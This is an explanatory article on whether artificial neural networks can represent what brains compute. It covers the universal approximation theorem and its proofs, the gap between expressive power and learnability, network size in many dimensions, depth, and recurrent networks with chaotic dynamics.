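# Can artificial neural networks represent what the brain computes? Universal approximation, learnability and the differences from real neurons

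## What would it mean for an artificial network to represent what a brain computes?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units that loosely resemble nerve cells. Because the idea came from the nervous system, people have long asked whether a large enough network could do whatever a brain does. The universal approximation theorem, which dates from the late 1980s, states that a network with enough units can come as close as desired to any continuous function (one without sudden jumps) over a limited range of inputs. This seems to imply that it could, but whether the theorem settles the question depends on what "do whatever a brain does" means, and partly on how much the artificial units have in common with real neurons.

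The resemblance goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed that each neuron is a logic device, either on or off, and that networks of these devices can perform simple calculations with true and false statements (Yasemin Saplakoglu, *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, Quanta Magazine, 2025). In most current networks, by contrast, the units output a continuous range of numbers, and training sets the strengths of the connections.

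### Artificial neurons

An artificial neuron takes in several numbers and puts out one. It multiplies each input by a weight, which sets how strongly that input counts and in which direction, and adds up the products. It then adds a further number, the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. In the perceptron, an early design that Michael Nielsen describes in his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, this last step is a simple threshold: the output is 1 if the weighted sum is large enough and 0 if it is not. The sigmoid neuron replaces the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve,

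$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $z$ is the total. Suppose a sigmoid neuron has inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.5. The total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the output is σ(1), or about 0.73. Another common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive totals as they are and turns negative ones into zero.

A network arranges its neurons in layers. The input layer holds the data, one or more hidden layers transform them, and the output layer gives the result. A network with three inputs, four hidden neurons and one output neuron has 21 adjustable numbers: 16 weights and 5 biases. In a feedforward network signals travel only from input to output, while a recurrent network also has loops. Extra layers would add nothing without the activation function, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The physicist Halverson (2026) points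 out in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that the model would then amount to linear regression and fail on any interesting non-linear problem.

Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. If the neuron above should have put out 1, its squared error is (0.73 − 1)², about 0.072. Gradient descent works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

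$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights and biases, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient (the list of slopes, one for each weight or bias), and $\eta$ is the step size. With a step size of 1, one update changes the example's weights to about 2.11 and −0.95 and its bias to −0.39. The output rises to 0.78 and the loss falls to 0.051. Real training repeats this update over many examples, and the backpropagation algorithm computes the slopes for the hidden layers.

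In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list four ingredients of any deep learning system: the architecture, the data, the task, expressed as a loss function, and the learning rule. All four are explicit, and a researcher can record every weight and gradient during training. Yet Simon and colleagues write that no unified scientific framework explains why trained networks perform as well as they do.

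### Biological neurons

A biological neuron receives inputs at synapses, the junctions where one cell influences another, usually by releasing a chemical. Most synapses are on the dendrites, the branches that spread out from the cell body. An active synapse briefly raises or lowers the voltage across the cell's membrane. A typical neuron in the upper layers of the mammalian cortex receives on the order of 8,000 excitatory (voltage-raising) inputs, according to *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo*.

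These small voltage changes travel along the dendrites towards the cell body, weakening on the way, and combine. If the net rise passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that usually begins where the axon leaves the cell body. The axon is the long fibre that carries the spike to synapses on other cells. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so a stronger input can make them more frequent but not bigger.

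In the textbook comparison, synaptic strength corresponds to the weight, the combining of voltages to the sum, the threshold to the bias, and the rate of spiking to the output number. Physiologists regard this picture as a simplification. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* (Stingl, Draguhn and Both, 2024) reports that decades of research have found dendrites to be much more complex than the model in which they passively pass signals on for simple addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* also notes that real neurons are far more varied than the interchangeable units of a typical network, and that a weight can change sign during training, whereas a synapse cannot switch between exciting and inhibiting.

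Even the number of neurons in a human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the familiar figure of 86 billion lacks proper justification and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. The larger difficulty for any comparison is that researchers have to infer a brain's architecture, data, task and learning rule, which Simon and colleagues can observe directly in an artificial network.

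### Two uses of the universal approximation theorem

People cite the theorem to argue that brain-like machines are possible. Their argument is roughly that a brain turns inputs, such as signals from the eyes, into outputs, such as commands to muscles, and anything that does this computes a function. Since networks can approximate functions, they conclude that some network does what the brain does. In *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of his textbook, Nielsen remarks that almost any process one can imagine counts as computing a function, including naming a piece of music from a short sample. The blogger Brendan Fortuner went further in *Can neural networks solve any problem?*, arguing that if functions can model human intelligence, then the tools to reproduce it already exist. The research paper *Inferring Mesoscale Models of Neural Computation* (2017) cites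 the theorem to argue that artificial networks can in theory model a sufficiently complex neural microcircuit, a small circuit of real neurons.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who hold that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, set out and reject this argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They accept that the theorem removes representational capacity as the bottleneck, but they object that it does not guarantee that training on finite data will find the right weights. They add that it covers fixed functions on bounded sets of inputs, while living things face open and shifting conditions. It also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, which they doubt in the case of human intelligence.

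The point about training is widely accepted. Halverson makes it to an audience of string theorists, and so does the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), which compares a network to the programming language C. C can express any computable program, but that is little help to someone who does not know what to write. Training may still succeed where no theorem guarantees it, so Landgrebe and Smith need their separate argument about unstable functions to show that success is impossible rather than just unproven.

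The theorem is also used to explain why deep learning works. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, one of the papers that proved the theorem, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) asked whether networks' successes at the time were flukes due to selective reporting and a lucky choice of problems. They concluded that the successes reflected a general capability, and that any failure must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target.

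Universal approximation is a weak explanation for the success of neural networks. *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, a post from UC San Diego, calls it "a rather boring result" because any sufficiently well-behaved class of functions has the property. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that ordinary polynomials have it, so it cannot explain why networks succeed at tasks where polynomials do badly. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) still presents the universal approximation theorems as the mathematical justification for the power of networks, but adds that they guarantee nothing about efficiency, training or performance on new data.

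### Three claims behind one word

When someone asserts that a network can represent what a brain computes, the assertion may be any of three:

- The network gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs.
- The network's internal steps correspond to the brain's.
- Training can find the network.

(Philosophers of mind also use "represent" for a mental state's being about something, as a belief may be about Paris. That is a different topic.)

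Cognitive scientists call two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also do so by the same algorithm and with the same basic operations. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) traces this distinction to Zenon Pylyshyn. A printed multiplication table and a child doing long multiplication are weakly equivalent over the range of the table, but they share no steps. Nielsen's proof of the universal approximation theorem divides the range of inputs into small intervals and gives each one a pair of hidden neurons that sets the output there, which he describes as effectively building a lookup table. A network built this way could match a brain's every output and have nothing else in common with it.

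A recent case is Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's behaviour, even on tasks outside its training, better than models that psychologists designed for those tasks. Richardson and colleagues nevertheless class it as at most weakly equivalent to human cognition. Small changes of wording that change how people understand a task do not change how the model treats it, and the model often still fits people's choices when experimenters remove the instructions or make them misleading. Some of this is also a failure to give the same outputs as people on inputs that the original tests left out, so a model that matches people on one set of inputs may not match them on a wider set.

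*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) argues that no amount of behavioural testing could establish which internal steps the brain uses. If one kind of network fails to explain an ability, many other designs with the same computing power remain, and behaviour alone will not identify the right one. On this view, the only way to discover the brain's computational architecture is to examine brains.

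The claim about training concerns a procedure as well as a network. One training method may find weights that another never reaches, and a person could in principle set by hand weights that no known method finds. If training can find a function, the network can represent it, but the reverse does not follow. The following sections test each claim in turn, starting with the claim about outputs.

### Shalizi's ladder

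Between "a suitable network exists" and "training will produce it" there are several intermediate claims. The statistician Cosma Shalizi separated them in *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024), a short page in his online notebooks. In plain words, his distinctions run as follows:

1. Some network of the given kind computes the function exactly.
2. Networks of that kind can come as close to the function as desired.
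3. Where the function is the true one, it has the lowest expected loss, and nothing else does as well. (Expected loss is the average over everything that could occur, as opposed to the average over a sample.)
4. No network reaches the lowest possible expected loss, but networks whose loss gets ever closer to that limit also get ever closer to the function.
5. The network that best fits a finite set of data converges on the true function as the data grow.
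6. Some algorithm, working from finite data, delivers networks that converge in this way.
7. Some algorithm that runs in a practical amount of time does so.
8. Gradient descent, or one of its close relatives, does so.

Universal approximation is the second rung, and a parabola shows how it differs from the first. The graph of a ReLU network with one input and one output is made of straight segments, so no finite network of this kind equals a parabola, but adding units can bring the segments as close to the curve as we like. The same example explains the fourth rung, since a wider network can always come closer to the parabola and so no network is the best.

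The choice of loss matters from the third rung, although finite data become a consideration only at the fifth. Minimising squared error gives the average output for each input, while minimising absolute error gives the median. When the noise in the outputs is lopsided, these are different functions, and at most one of them is the function the researcher wanted.

Work on the fifth rung goes back further than the usual contrast between existence and learning suggests. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White pointed out in 1989 that a statistical technique called the method of sieves could provide convergence results for networks. In this method, the number of hidden units grows with the number of training examples, but slowly enough that the network does not simply fit the noise. White had already established such results.

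Such results establish where the best-fitting network ends up, but not how to find it. Shalizi jokes in class that "argmin", the mathematical symbol for the best-fitting choice, is a theoretical statistician's way of saying "that's not my problem". Exhaustive search is possible in principle, but trying just ten values for each of the small network's 21 adjustable numbers means testing 10²¹ combinations, which would take more than 30,000 years at a billion per second. Gradient descent is much faster because it follows only the local slope, but for the same reason it may never reach the best fit.

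Even the top rung of the ladder describes what happens as data grow without limit, but engineers and animals have only a finite amount. "Learnable" should therefore have a stricter meaning than the ladder gives it, namely that a stated training procedure finds suitable weights from a feasible amount of data and computation. "Representable" covers the two lowest rungs. The claim about internal steps is not on the ladder, because every rung concerns which function a network computes rather than how it computes it.

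## What does the universal approximation theorem guarantee, and how large a network does it need?

The universal approximation theorem applies to the simplest kind of feedforward network, which has one hidden layer and an output neuron that just adds up what reaches it. With $N$ hidden units, such a network computes

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, $\sigma$ is the activation function, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and bias of hidden unit $i$, and $a_i$ is the weight on its connection to the output. If $\sigma$ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any continuous function $f$ on a closed, bounded region of inputs and any error $\varepsilon > 0$, some choice of $N$, weights and biases keeps the network's output within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ at every point of the region.

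### The conditions

Continuity matters because a network with a continuous activation function cannot jump. If the target is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, any continuous curve that rises from 0 to 1 has to pass through 0.5, where it is wrong by half a unit. But the error can be confined to a small range of inputs. Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, a set of university course notes, replaces the jump with a steep ramp, which is wrong only on the ramp itself and can be as short as we like. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved a general version. For any division of the inputs into a finite number of categories (leaving aside pathological divisions), some network comes close to the right label everywhere except on a set of inputs whose total volume is as small as we like.

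A bounded, closed region, which mathematicians call compact, has a finite extent and includes its own edges. The set of all images with pixel brightness from 0 to 1 is an example. Without a bound, the guarantee fails because a ReLU network with one input computes a straight line beyond its last bend, so it cannot stay close to a parabola over all inputs. The guarantee can also fail if the region excludes its edges. The function 1/x is continuous for all inputs above 0, but it grows without limit as the input approaches 0, and no network's output does that.

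The error bound holds at every point of the region, which is a stronger guarantee than a small average error. The network usually can't match the target function exactly. Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, points out that sums of sigmoids are smooth, so they can't exactly equal a function with a corner, such as |x|. However, Hornik and colleagues proved that a network with $n$ hidden units can produce any chosen outputs exactly at $n$ different points.

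The theorem sets no limit on the number of hidden units or the size of the weights, and both depend on the target function and the allowed error. So it does not guarantee that any single network, however large, can approximate every function by changing only its weights.

### How mathematicians reached the theorem

In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov showed that addition and functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of several variables exactly. Thirty years later, Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out that this construction has the form of a neural network. But Kolmogorov's one-variable functions have to change with the function being built, whereas a real network uses the same activation function throughout. Funahashi raised this objection, as did Hornik and colleagues, who concluded that Kolmogorov's result could not explain the successes of networks in practice.

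Three proofs for fixed activation functions appeared in 1989. The journals had received Funahashi's paper in May 1988, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White's in September, and Cybenko's in October. Funahashi expressed the target function as an integral, in effect a network with infinitely many hidden units, and replaced the integral with a finite sum. Hornik and colleagues used the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which generalises Weierstrass's result about polynomials. They allowed any "squashing" activation function that rises from 0 to 1, even one with jumps.

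Cybenko argued by contradiction, starting from the assumption that there is a continuous function networks cannot approximate. By a standard theorem of functional analysis, there would then be a distribution of positive and negative "charge" over the inputs, not zero everywhere, against which the output of every network averages to zero. If the sigmoids are steep enough, each hidden unit tests which side of a flat boundary an input lies on, so the total charge on either side of every such boundary must be zero. Only a distribution that is zero everywhere has this property, so no such function exists. The proof doesn't show how to find the weights or estimate how many units the network needs.

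According to *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, Moshe Leshno and three colleagues proved in 1993 that a continuous activation function gives universal approximation with one hidden layer if and only if it is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because they limit the degree of the output. For example, if each hidden unit squares its weighted sum, the output is quadratic however many units there are, and no quadratic follows a cubic curve closely.

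### A proof for one input

For a function with only one input, we can build the network by hand. The construction in Sutherland's notes approximates a function $g$ on the interval from 0 to 1 using threshold units, which output 0 below a certain point and 1 from there on.

1. Let $M$ be the steepness of $g$ at its steepest, so that moving the input by a distance $d$ changes $g$ by at most $Md$. Cut the interval into pieces of width $\varepsilon/M$. This takes $M/\varepsilon$ pieces, rounded up.
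2. Place one threshold unit at the left end of each piece.
3. Give the unit at 0 an output weight of $g(0)$. Give every other unit an output weight equal to the change in $g$ since the previous cut.
4. For an input $x$, the units at or to the left of $x$ are on. Their weights add up to the value of $g$ at the nearest cut on the left, because the weights are successive changes in $g$.
5. The input is at most $\varepsilon/M$ away from that cut, so $g(x)$ differs from the output by at most $M \times \varepsilon/M = \varepsilon$.

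For example, the parabola $g(x)=x^2$ has slope $2x$, which is at most 2 on this interval, so $M=2$. For an error of 0.4, the pieces have width 0.2, and the network needs five units.

| Unit switches on at | Value of $x^2$ there | Output weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

At $x=0.7$ the first four units are on and the output is 0.04 + 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.36. The true value is 0.49, so the error is 0.13. The largest error is at $x=1$, where the output is 0.64 instead of 1. Reducing the guaranteed error to 0.1 takes 20 units, and to 0.01 takes 200. Sutherland notes that we can use fewer units by adding one only when $g$ has changed by $\varepsilon$, instead of at regular intervals. This halves the number of units for the parabola.

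Some continuous functions have no maximum steepness. The square root, for example, is infinitely steep at 0. But the construction still works for any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval, because the pieces can be made narrow enough that the function changes by at most $\varepsilon$ within each one.

Sigmoid units can replace the threshold units if their weights are large. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen gives each hidden neuron a weight of 1,000 and sets its bias to −1,000 times the position of the step, so a step at 0.2 needs a bias of −200. The neuron's output then rises from 0.01 to 0.99 over a distance of about 0.009. ReLU units produce ramps instead of steps, so they fit a smooth target much better. Five of them can join the points of the parabola at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 with straight lines, which reduces the largest error from 0.36 to 0.01.

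### The cost in many dimensions

With two inputs the pieces become small square cells, with three they become cubes, and the network has to store a value for each cell. If each axis needs $M/\varepsilon$ pieces, $d$ inputs need about $(M/\varepsilon)^d$ cells. A greyscale picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 100 inputs, and dividing each axis into 10 pieces of length 0.1 gives 10¹⁰⁰ cells, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. This exponential growth is an example of the curse of dimensionality.

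A cleverer construction would not help in general. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains that continuity imposes very little structure on a function as a whole, because its values in one small region can be almost unrelated to its values in another. A method that works for every continuous function must therefore handle each region separately. Cybenko suspected in 1989 that the great majority of approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

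Sutherland applies the point to human intelligence. The theorem guarantees that some network approximates the next bit of a very smart person's response to any text of up to 128,000 bytes. But there are about 10³⁰⁸⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, and the theorem would still hold if the only suitable network were a lookup table with an entry for each. Anyone who argues from universal approximation that a machine could match a brain therefore also needs a reason to think the network would be of a feasible size.

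### Functions with limited Fourier content

The count of 10¹⁰⁰ is for the worst continuous functions, and functions with more structure can cost far less. In 1993 Andrew Barron identified a class of such functions with the help of the Fourier transform, which breaks a function down into waves of different frequencies. If $|\hat f(\omega)|$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $\omega$, Barron's quantity is

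$$B(f)=\int \lVert\omega\rVert\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega$$

This adds up the strengths of all the waves, counting each in proportion to its frequency. It is small for functions that vary gently and large for functions with strong, rapid ripples. Barron proved that if $B(f)$ is finite, then for every $k$ there is a network with one hidden layer of $k$ units whose mean squared error is at most

$$\frac{C\,B(f)^2}{k}$$

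where $C$ depends on the region and on mathematical conventions. The typical error is the square root of this, so it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ whatever the number of inputs. Halving it takes four times as many units. Halving the side of a grid cell in 100 dimensions, by contrast, multiplies the number of cells by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

The proof resembles an opinion poll, whose accuracy depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. Barron first wrote the target as an average over an infinite population of hidden units. If we draw $k$ units from this population at random and average their outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of a single draw divided by $k$. At least one sample of $k$ units must have an error no larger than this expectation, and those units form the network.

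Zhao qualifies the result in several ways. The bound is on average error, so the network may still be badly wrong on rare inputs. Many continuous functions have an infinite $B(f)$, and where it is finite it may grow with the number of inputs, though for bell-shaped Gaussian functions it can grow as slowly as the square root of that number. A function with a large $B(f)$ can also be simple. Making a single wave in one direction ten times as rapid multiplies $B(f)$ by ten and the number of units given by the bound by a hundred, but the function is still a single wave. Applying the bound to a brain would require knowing the function the brain computes well enough to estimate its Fourier content.

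### Depth and composition

Funahashi asked in 1989 whether networks with more than one hidden layer could reach the same error with fewer units. For some functions, deeper networks need far fewer units.

Consider the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 over the second. Two ReLU units produce it:

$$t(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$$

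Applying the same function again in a second layer produces two tents side by side, and each further layer doubles the number of tents. Ten layers of two units each therefore produce a sawtooth with 512 teeth, or 1,024 straight segments. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend, so 1,024 segments need 1,023 units instead of 20. An approximation that stays within less than half a tooth's height of the sawtooth needs just as many, because it must still cross the halfway line 1,024 times and each straight segment can cross it only once. Matus Telgarsky's work on the advantages of depth uses this sawtooth construction.

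*DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* reports a more general count by Guido Montúfar. For one input and five hidden layers of four ReLU units, his formula shows that the best choice of weights gives at least 1,280 segments. The same 20 units in one hidden layer give at most 21. This count alone does not establish *DL101*'s conclusion that depth is fundamentally more powerful than width. The five-layer network has only 93 adjustable numbers, so it cannot set 1,280 segments independently. Most of them repeat a pattern, as the teeth of the sawtooth do. Depth saves units only when the target has a structure that the layers can reuse.

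One such structure is composition, in which a function of many inputs combines them a few at a time. Suppose a function of 100 inputs works like a knockout tournament, with 99 matches that each turn two numbers into one. A grid of side 0.1 has 100 cells for each match, or 9,900 in all, instead of 10¹⁰⁰. The number needed is somewhat higher because errors in early rounds carry over into later ones. A deep network can compute the rounds in successive layers.

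Depth can also make up for a lack of width. ReLU networks only slightly wider than their number of inputs are universal if they can have any number of layers, at least when error is averaged over the inputs. As with one wide layer, the network may still need to be unreasonably large.

### From algorithms to networks

We can also judge how hard a function is by how many steps it takes to compute. Threshold networks with one hidden layer can represent every function whose inputs and outputs are all 0s and 1s, though some of these functions need a number of units that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But if a computer program can calculate such a function in $T$ steps, there is a network for it whose size grows no faster than $T^2$.

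In *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (June 2026), Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues extended this approach to functions of real numbers. They object that classical approximation theory measures a function's difficulty only by its smoothness. By that measure, the square-root function is as hard as a typical path of Brownian motion, the jagged track of a randomly moving particle, even though a schoolchild can learn square roots and such a path has no short description.

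Their paper also simplifies the condition for universality. Leshno's theorem rules out polynomial activation functions, but only for networks with one hidden layer. A deeper network that can square numbers can also multiply them, because

$$xy=\tfrac12\left[(x+y)^2-x^2-y^2\right]$$

A network that can multiply and add can build any polynomial, and by Weierstrass's theorem polynomials can approximate every continuous function. Kratsios and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of feedforward networks, universality requires only one non-affine operation, meaning one that is more than a weighted sum plus a constant. The class includes networks with modern components such as the attention operation in language models. The two main conditions are that the network can apply its operations side by side and that the operations are "tame", which excludes those that oscillate infinitely often, such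 as a sine wave over the whole number line. Convolutional networks, which many image-recognition systems use, restrict their weights in ways that can break the guarantee.

A circuit is a fixed sequence of elementary operations, called gates, without loops. The main quantitative result is that if a circuit computes a function to within $\varepsilon$, some network computes it to within $2\varepsilon$, and the circuit determines how large the network has to be. The proof replaces each gate with a small network and keeps the wiring. When the gates only add and multiply, the network is comparable in size to the circuit. Its number of non-zero weights grows at most in proportion to the circuit's depth times the sum of the circuit's width and number of wires. For circuits that also take maximums, roots or reciprocals, the general bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with depth. With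 two-input gates and a depth of 30, that factor is at least 2³⁰, or about a billion. Kratsios and colleagues describe such factors as a worst case. Their bounds don't cover the precision of the weights or the training time.

Their example of the potential savings is finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a road network. With 10 towns there are 45 possible direct roads, so the function has 45 inputs, and a grid of side 0.1 has 10⁴⁵ cells. A standard algorithm needs only about 1,000 updates, each checking whether a detour through some third town is shorter than the best route so far. ReLU units can make this comparison exactly, since the smaller of $x$ and $y$ is $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$. A deep ReLU network can therefore solve the problem with a few thousand units.

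A brain is a physical system of limited size, so the functions it computes are not arbitrary continuous functions, and there is no reason to think the curse of dimensionality means that imitating them would take 10¹⁰⁰ units. If someone could write out what a brain does as a circuit, the compilation theorem would give an upper limit on the size of a matching network, but nobody has such a circuit. The question of network size therefore becomes a question of how much computation the brain does, which only neuroscience can answer.

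### Other universal approximators

Polynomials are also universal approximators, and so are decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Sutherland remarks that people rarely say decision trees can do anything, although this is as true of them as it is of neural networks.

Girosi and Poggio (1989), in *Networks and the Best Approximation Property*, made the same point in the year the network proofs appeared. They showed that radial basis function networks are also universal approximators. These networks are closely related to kernel methods, which make predictions from the similarity between a new input and stored examples. Because so many schemes are universal approximators, Girosi and Poggio called the property "not very useful" for telling them apart.

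They proposed a stricter test, which a family of networks of fixed size passes if it always contains a best approximation to the target. Networks of sigmoid units fail. For example, two sigmoid units with nearly equal biases and large, opposite output weights can approximate a certain smooth bump ever more closely but never match it exactly, and the weights grow without limit as the approximation improves. Radial basis function networks with fixed centres pass. Yet the networks that failed went on to dominate the field, so this property does not explain their success either.

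Because almost any non-affine network is universal, Kratsios and colleagues advise comparing modern architectures on other grounds, such as the kinds of solution they favour and how well they train. Universality is also no evidence that artificial networks resemble brains, since polynomials are universal too.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem says nothing about size beyond the fact that some finite number of units is enough. The results on Fourier content, depth and circuits fill part of this gap, but only for functions that are known to have the right structure. It is also silent on three other matters:

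- How much data training needs. A family of networks that can produce any outputs on a finite list of inputs can fit random answers as easily as correct ones, so a perfect fit does not show that the network will be right about new inputs. Sutherland shows that, for a universal family as a whole, no fixed number of examples can guarantee accurate classification whatever the source of the data.
- Whether training finds the weights. The proofs either construct the weights from a target that is already known or show only that they exist.
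- What the network does outside the region. The five-unit network for the parabola outputs 0.64 for every input above 0.8. At an input of 3 the true value is 9, and adding more units between 0 and 1 would not bring the output above 1.

The theorem also assumes that the output depends only on the present input, whereas a brain's response depends on what has happened to it before.

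## Does the guarantee extend to a brain, which has memory and runs in time?

The universal approximation theorem covers only fixed functions of the present input, but a brain's response also depends on the past. A barman who hears "same again, please", for example, pours whatever the customer had before. Mathematicians call a system like this a dynamical system. It has a state, which holds everything about the past that affects what the system does next, and a rule for how the state changes. *Reservoir Computing* (2025) explains that feedforward networks approximate functions, while recurrent networks, whose loops keep activity going, approximate dynamical systems.

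A brain's state would include the voltage of every neuron, the concentrations of many chemicals and the strengths of the synapses, which change as the brain learns. If $x$ is the list of all these quantities, the rule of change is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=F(x)$$

The brain's output depends on its history, but $F$ is a fixed function of the present state. If $F$ is continuous and the state stays within a bounded, closed region, the ordinary universal approximation theorem applies to $F$.

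### From a rule to a recurrent network

Funahashi and Nakamura used this idea in 1993 to extend the theorem to recurrent networks. Trischler and D'Eleuterio restate the result in *Synthesis of recurrent neural networks for dynamical system simulation* (2015). Suppose that $F$ has continuous slopes and that the state stays in a bounded region for a finite time $T$. Then, for any allowed error, some recurrent network will stay within that error of the true state until time $T$ if it starts in the right state.

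The construction starts with a feedforward network that approximates the rule, so that $F(x)\approx A\,\sigma(Bx+\theta)$, where $A$ and $B$ are tables of weights and $\theta$ is the list of biases. If we write $h$ for the hidden units' totals, $Bx+\theta$, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=A\,\sigma(h),\qquad \frac{dh}{dt}=B\,\frac{dx}{dt}=BA\,\sigma(h)$$

The second equation no longer contains $x$. The hidden units drive one another through the weights $BA$, which form the loops, and the output units add up the results to give the state. The full version also has a very slow leak in each unit. The weights never change while the network runs. If the network models a brain that learns, changes in the brain's synapses appear as changes in the activity of the network's units.

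Funahashi and Nakamura's theorem covers systems that receive no outside input, but Chow and Li extended it in 2000 to systems with bounded inputs. *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar theorem for more lifelike units, which are modelled on the neurons of small animals such as worms and leeches and respond at a speed that varies with their input.

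### How quickly errors can grow

A good approximation of the rule does not guarantee a good approximation of the trajectory, the path the state takes over time. A small error in the rule moves the state slightly off the true trajectory, and the next change then starts from the wrong place. To find out how far the trajectories can diverge, let $e$ be the largest error in the rule and $K$ the rule's sensitivity, so that two states a distance $d$ apart have rates of change that differ by at most $Kd$. Suppose the brain and the network start in the same state.

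1. After a while the two states are a distance $d$ apart. Even if the network had the rule exactly right, this distance would make their rates of change differ by up to $Kd$.
2. The error in the rule adds at most $e$ to the difference.
3. The gap therefore grows at a rate of at most $Kd+e$.
4. A gap that starts at zero and always grows at exactly this rate reaches the following size at time $T$, so the real gap cannot be larger:

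$$d(T)\le\frac{e}{K}\left(\exp(KT)-1\right)$$

To check the formula, note that the right-hand side grows at the rate $e\exp(KT)$, which equals $K$ times the right-hand side plus $e$.

Suppose the state variables run from 0 to 1, the error in the rule is one millionth per second, and $K$ is 10 per second.

| Time (seconds) | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000015 |
| 1 | 0.0022 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 |
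| 2 | 48.5 |

After two seconds the bound is far larger than the whole range of the variables, so it no longer usefully limits the error. To be as accurate after two seconds as it was after one, the network would need a rule about 22,000 times more accurate, and each further second would require another 22,000-fold improvement. The theorem still holds, because it allows a larger network for each longer time, but that network may have to be enormous.

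This bound describes the worst case, and the networks that Trischler and D'Eleuterio trained on several simple systems did much better. One reason is that nearby trajectories converge in many systems. If the gap shrinks at a rate of 10 per second instead of growing, the same error in the rule never produces a gap of more than one ten-millionth.

Bishop (2022), in *Universal Time-Uniform Trajectory Approximation for Random Dynamical Systems with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved a guarantee of this kind for systems with random inputs over unlimited time. The system only has to forget past errors fast enough on average. In one of his examples, the system applies one of two rules at random at each step, and each rule stretches distances in one direction and halves them in the other. Distances can grow in a single step, but they shrink on average over two. A whole brain is unlikely to meet Bishop's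 condition, because a system that forgets its errors also forgets its starting state, and people remember childhood events for decades.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences between two trajectories grow exponentially until the trajectories are unrelated. To test how this affects a copied network, Yu and Huang (2024), in *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction*, built a recurrent "teacher" network of 200 randomly connected neurons and trained a "student" of the same form to predict the teacher's next step. When the teacher settled into a steady state or a regular cycle, the student predicted its future correctly. When the teacher was chaotic, the student still recovered the connections almost perfectly, but its activity eventually diverged from the teacher's, at different moments for different neurons.

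They also worked out how long the predictions last. If errors grow at a rate $\lambda$, the first step puts the student off by $\delta_0$, and we can tolerate an error of $\delta$, the time is roughly

$$T\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\delta}{\delta_0}$$

Because of the logarithm, making the copy more accurate extends the prediction only slightly. With $\lambda$ at 10 per second, an initial error a thousand times smaller adds 0.7 seconds.

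Disturbances spread in the cortex, but it is not certain that the cortex is chaotic. *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) found that one extra spike in a neuron of a rat's cortex causes about 28 further spikes in the neurons it connects to. In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* (2026), Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues used light to trigger spikes in single neurons of awake mice. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the other neurons they recorded were firing more, and fewer than 1% were firing less. The response soon faded, and it matched simulations of a network near a critical point, the border between activity dying out and taking over the network. Neither experiment followed a disturbance long enough to show whether it permanently changed the brain's later activity.

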